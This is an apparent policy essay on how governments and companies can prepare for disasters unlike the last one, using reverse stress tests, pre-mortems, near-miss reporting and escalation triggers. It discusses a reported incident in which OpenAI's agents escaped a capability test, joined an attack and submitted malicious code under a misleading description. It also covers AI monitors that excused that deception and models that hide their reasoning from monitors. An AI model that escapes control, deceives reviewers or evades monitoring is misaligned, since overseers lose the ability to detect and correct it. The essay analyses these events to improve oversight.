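Biological misuse, the risk that AI leaders most often named to *Axios* in private, is the clearest example of a danger that the break-in could draw attention away from. The two House bills that most resemble the July headlines, on kill switches and rogue agents, would do little to stop a person from using a chatbot to help make a pathogen. The measures that directly address biological misuse, such as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, grew out of work that began before the break-in. Legislators have not dropped any bill to make room for the new ones, so this doesn't prove that the break-in has led them to neglect biology. There would be stronger evidence if Congress had time for only one AI bill and chose the one with the best story behind it.

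Slower harms are at an even greater disadvantage. If companies gradually hand their decisions to AI systems, or lonely people come to depend on chatbots, there is no single date on which the harm happens, so no sponsor can introduce a bill two days later. A kill switch may also be the wrong remedy for some of these harms. It is valuable when a hospital can manage without its AI system, but a hospital that has relied on the system for years may not dare to shut it off. The Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which is a sensible start.

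The break-in may also give people too much confidence in reading what models write as they reason. Wijk and colleagues could explain why agents joined the attack because the agents wrote their reasons in fairly plain language, and OpenAI has responded by monitoring that reasoning more closely. This would help against a repeat. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked.

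Checking the reasoning is also difficult at this scale. According to the LessWrong discussion, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI computation, mostly to analyse a single week. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on OpenAI's own models, including one that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an AI reader failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading description, and a second AI reader partly excused the deception. The investigators saw no evidence that either had understated it on purpose. They could catch the mistake because they could go back to what the agent had written. If agents in a later incident write down less of their planning, investigators may be able to reconstruct the attack but not the reasons for it.

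## Methods for learning from a disaster without preparing only for its repeat

Banks, airlines and governments have methods of preparing for disasters unlike the last one. Some help planners imagine other kinds of failure, and others improve records of near misses. Researchers have tested the cheap methods on students and small teams, but have hardly tested the expensive ones.

### Reverse stress tests

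In an ordinary stress test, regulators start with a shock and calculate how much a bank would lose. In a *reverse stress test*, analysts start with the bank's failure and look for events that could cause it.

Suppose a bank with much the same weakness as Silicon Valley Bank has $16 billion of capital and $100 billion of government bonds, and each percentage-point rise in interest rates cuts the value of the bonds by about 6 per cent. If the bank had to sell the bonds, a rise of about 2.7 points would wipe out its capital. Analysts then look for something that could force a sale, such as withdrawals by customers who all work in one industry. They don't have to decide first whether rates are likely to rise, so years of low rates are less likely to make them overlook the danger.

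In its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve suggested that supervisors use reverse stress tests or pre-mortems to consider unusual events that could ruin a particular bank. It offered these as ideas rather than full proposals. In June 2023, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed might experiment with reverse stress tests, according to Banking Dive. The Fed has not made them part of its annual test. British regulators have required banks to run them since 2010, but bank failures are too rare for a simple comparison to show whether this has helped. The managers who run the tests choose which causes to consider, and can pick ones that sound absurd.

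### Several scenarios at once

The Fed's rules help explain why its stress tests kept resembling 2008. Barr (2023) explained in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* that the main scenario must include unemployment of at least 10 per cent and steep falls in house prices, conditions that have usually come with falling interest rates. He proposed adding a few exploratory scenarios that would not affect how much capital a bank must hold. He thought a small number might be enough because large banks have only a few types of business.

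A predictable test also encourages banks to prepare for the test itself. Barr (2025) described in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* how some banks bought cheap, short-term hedges against a deep recession much like the one in the test. The hedges cut their projected losses by billions of dollars, but would have become too expensive to renew in a real downturn.

Adding scenarios to a stress test helps only if the test counts the losses that matter. The Fed's first exploratory market shock included higher inflation, and the banks generally did better in it than in the main test. But it did not cover unrealised losses from rising interest rates, which were SVB's main weakness.

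The Fed has since adopted part of Barr's proposal. Feldberg (2024) told Congress that the Fed had introduced exploratory scenarios that year, though its core scenario had changed little in a decade. According to Barr's 2025 speech, the Fed has explored high inflation in a weak economy and the failure of large non-bank firms. The scenario that counts towards capital requirements is still a deep recession. In the 2026 version, unemployment reaches 10 per cent, house prices fall 30 per cent and the three-month interest rate drops to 0.1 per cent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

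In Britain, Hallett's Covid-19 inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on a single worst-case scenario and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government ran a large one in autumn 2025. Participants in Exercise Alice had also raised the right questions in 2016, so the 2025 exercise is better judged by what officials change afterwards.

### Pre-mortems and red teams

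In a *pre-mortem*, a leader tells a team to imagine that its plan has failed badly. Each person works alone to write down possible reasons for the failure, including ones that seem impolite to mention. The team members take turns reading out their reasons until the list is complete, and the leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a project premortem*, a 2007 article in Harvard Business Review. He wrote that a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington had found that imagining that an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30 per cent. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this misreports the result. People gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they imagined that the event had certainly happened, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons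 were.

Later experiments offer better support. Collins describes one from 2016 in which Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks, using either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges thought the pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. These teams were also better at spotting the surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based.

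It is less clear that people act on what they find in a pre-mortem. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems reduced overconfidence, but people blamed their imagined failures more on luck, weather and other things outside their control, and were no more likely to try to improve their results. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) found something similar in ten teams making video games. Each team listed about 18 reasons its project might fail, and excessive complexity was a common one, yet few teams simplified their games.

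A *red team* is a group whose job is to attack a plan. Hallett recommended that governments use red teams from outside the civil service to challenge their advice on emergencies, partly because Britain's advisers had agreed with one another too readily. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people thought more originally when someone in their group really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. This finding gives some support for using outsiders, but it is far from showing that red teams prevent disasters.

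AI companies use the same term for people who try to make a model misbehave. Their work is useful, but it tests the model and not the company's plans. A company could attack its models every day without anyone challenging its belief that its test computers are isolated.

### Considering the opposite

People can reduce anchoring by listing reasons why the starting value might be wrong. In a 2000 experiment, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer took a used car to German mechanics and dealers, mentioned either a high or a low price, and asked them what the car was worth. Those who heard the high price gave higher valuations. When the researchers also asked why the price they had mentioned might be wrong, the gap between the two groups shrank by about two-thirds.

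Asking people for too many reasons can backfire. Sanna (2004) had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, and the effect of listing them depended on how easily they came to mind. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely, another example of the availability heuristic.

The car experiment concerned a price, so it is weak evidence about people whose judgments start from a whole disaster. An engineer could still consider the opposite by writing down three reasons why the next wave might be higher than the last. But this can improve an estimate without leading anyone to build a higher wall. TEPCO's staff had calculations showing that a much higher wave was possible and did not act on them.

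### Reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and sends out warnings. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

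Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, so nobody knows how much the reports contributed. Reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is, because people choose whether to file them. An increase in reports may only mean that pilots trust the system more.

To estimate a rate, someone also has to measure exposure. If a company's AI agents run for a million hours without a serious incident, and incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 per million hours. (At that rate, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent.) A year without a serious incident at a small company is therefore weak evidence of safety.

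AI companies would need reports from people as well as automatic alerts. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But requiring companies to report every near miss could produce more reports than officials could read. A reasonable compromise would be to make reporting voluntary and confidential for minor events, and mandatory for escapes and deception by AI systems.

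### Independent investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes, but it does not regulate airlines and cannot fine them. It establishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot order them. It also investigated Uber's fatal crash in Tempe and published its findings on the car's design.

Wijk and colleagues had much less power at OpenAI. An AI investigation board would need the right to preserve records, question staff, examine a company's safeguards and publish what it finds.

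Inquiries that use legal powers take longer. Hallett could compel witnesses to produce documents and testify under oath, and her team disclosed more than 18,000 documents to participants in the first part of her inquiry. She published her first report in July 2024. Sweden instead used a commission of experts, which published its first report in December 2020, during the pandemic. A board with legal powers could still report quickly by publishing early facts within weeks and its full analysis later.

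Even a good investigation achieves little if nobody follows it up. According to the Fed's review of SVB, internal studies after 2008 found that supervisors paid too little attention to unlikely but severe events and often failed to make banks fix problems quickly. The studies influenced later supervision, but the Fed never formally completed them, and its supervisors were again slow to act at SVB.

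### Triggers agreed in advance

A government can decide before an emergency which events will require action. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, so officials do not have to wait for an outbreak or argue about whether one case is serious enough.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a similar method for AI, with eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination ("escalate"), a warning to others ("alert") or no international response ("discard"). The criteria include harm, spread across borders and whether several small incidents share a cause. Incidents escalate immediately if they involve help with a biological or similar weapon, theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, even if nobody has been hurt.

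They tried the criteria on ten incidents and escalated five, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code. Two became alerts. They discarded three, including an alleged ricin plot in India that they ruled out because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The cause of a serious incident may still be uncertain when a warning would be most useful, a problem that Donald Hobson raised on LessWrong.

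The test is a useful exercise but weak evidence that the criteria work. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to incidents they had chosen, and accept that others might reach different verdicts, so the result seems to depend on who does the scoring. They also report that two clusters of smaller harms passed the test for severity once combined, but neither reached the required level in any single category on a scale with numerical definitions.

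The July break-in would probably have met the criterion for loss of control, whereas it was uncertain whether California's SB 53 required anyone to report it. But people can escalate an event only after they notice it, and OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack until 19 July. A trigger therefore also needs good monitoring. Gomez and colleagues add that developers are usually the only people who can see the early signs, but also have the least incentive to report them.

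Some harms are ongoing and have no starting date. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 per cent had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. If such figures alone set off an alarm, it would never stop. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators set a tolerance and respond when the rate rises unusually far or fast, as banks do with fraud. Companies would first have to agree on what to count. A tolerance set at today's rate could also make today's harm seem acceptable, as happened with the shuttle's damaged seals.

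### Acting quickly without making mistakes permanent

Legislators can also pass a rule soon after a disaster and set a date to review it. Congress did this with the Patriot Act, which it passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. An expiry date makes legislators debate a rule again, but they may still keep it, as Congress did in 2006 when it made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent.

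The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that laws passed in a financial crisis should expire unless legislators renew them, because legislators know too little when they write such laws. Her critic John Coffee replies that serious financial reform is possible only after a crash. Once the public loses interest, he argues, the industry still has lobbyists, and an expiry date gives them a chance to remove the law.

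Coffee's objection is strong. Insurance purchases after floods and firms' cash reserves after hurricanes suggest that concern fades quickly, and South Korea changed its laws soon after MERS, while people still remembered it. A government that waits for a perfect investigation may no longer have enough votes to pass its recommendations.

A review without automatic expiry avoids much of the problem, because the rule stays in force unless legislators change it. SB 53 has a version of this review, in which a state agency must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. How easily a government can undo its first response also matters. Japan could restart reactors that it had suspended but not dismantled. After an AI incident, legislators could reasonably require reports and preserve evidence immediately, then take longer over detailed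 technical rules that might suit only the last accident.

### Starting from dangerous capabilities

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that do not start from a past disaster. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Under these frameworks, a company names a capability that could cause great harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It decides what test result would be worrying, tests its models, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches that level.

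This can lead to action before anyone is hurt. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and similar weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. No known attack had prompted the decision. This is an advantage over rules that depend on past incidents, particularly for engineered pandemics, because the first one could be catastrophic.

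But a framework covers only the dangers on its list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list in 2025, and gradual dependence on AI is hard to define as a capability of a single model. Companies also set their own thresholds and can change them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There is no good evidence yet on whether these frameworks prevent serious harm. The tests themselves can also be risky, as the July break-in showed. OpenAI was measuring a dangerous capability when its agents escaped.

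### One incident, three scenarios

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. In early 2026, according to Gomez and colleagues, security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for software. Gomez and colleagues classed this as a strong near miss because the possible harm was much greater than the actual harm.

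A planner can derive three scenarios from it:

- **A repeat.** Keep the cause and the scale the same. Another platform leaves its database open, and someone copies the tokens.
- **A worse version.** Keep the cause but change who finds it and how much they can do. Criminals get there before the researchers and take over thousands of agents, some of which can spend their owners' money or delete their files.
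- **A different route.** Keep the harm from the worse version and look for another cause, as in a reverse stress test. Nobody steals anything, but agents read one another's messages and adopt a harmful plan. OpenAI's agents did something like this on their message board in July.

The planner can then check possible safety measures against each scenario.

| | Secure the database | Cancel stolen tokens within minutes | Require the owner's approval for payments and deletions |
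|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Prevents it | Limits the damage | Does not stop the theft |
| Worse version | Prevents it | Limits the damage | Prevents much of the harm |
| Different route | No effect | No effect | Prevents much of the harm |

Moltbook should secure its database first, since that weakness certainly existed. That alone would prepare it only for attacks that begin with an exposed database. Requiring owners' approval protects against more kinds of failure because it blocks a later step that two of the scenarios share. It will fail, though, if owners approve everything without reading it.

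The table does not show how likely each scenario is. The exposed database is good evidence that similar platforms may be insecure, but it provides almost no evidence about whether agents will adopt harmful plans from one another. To judge that, the planner would need other evidence, such as the transcripts from July and tests of agents that share a message board.
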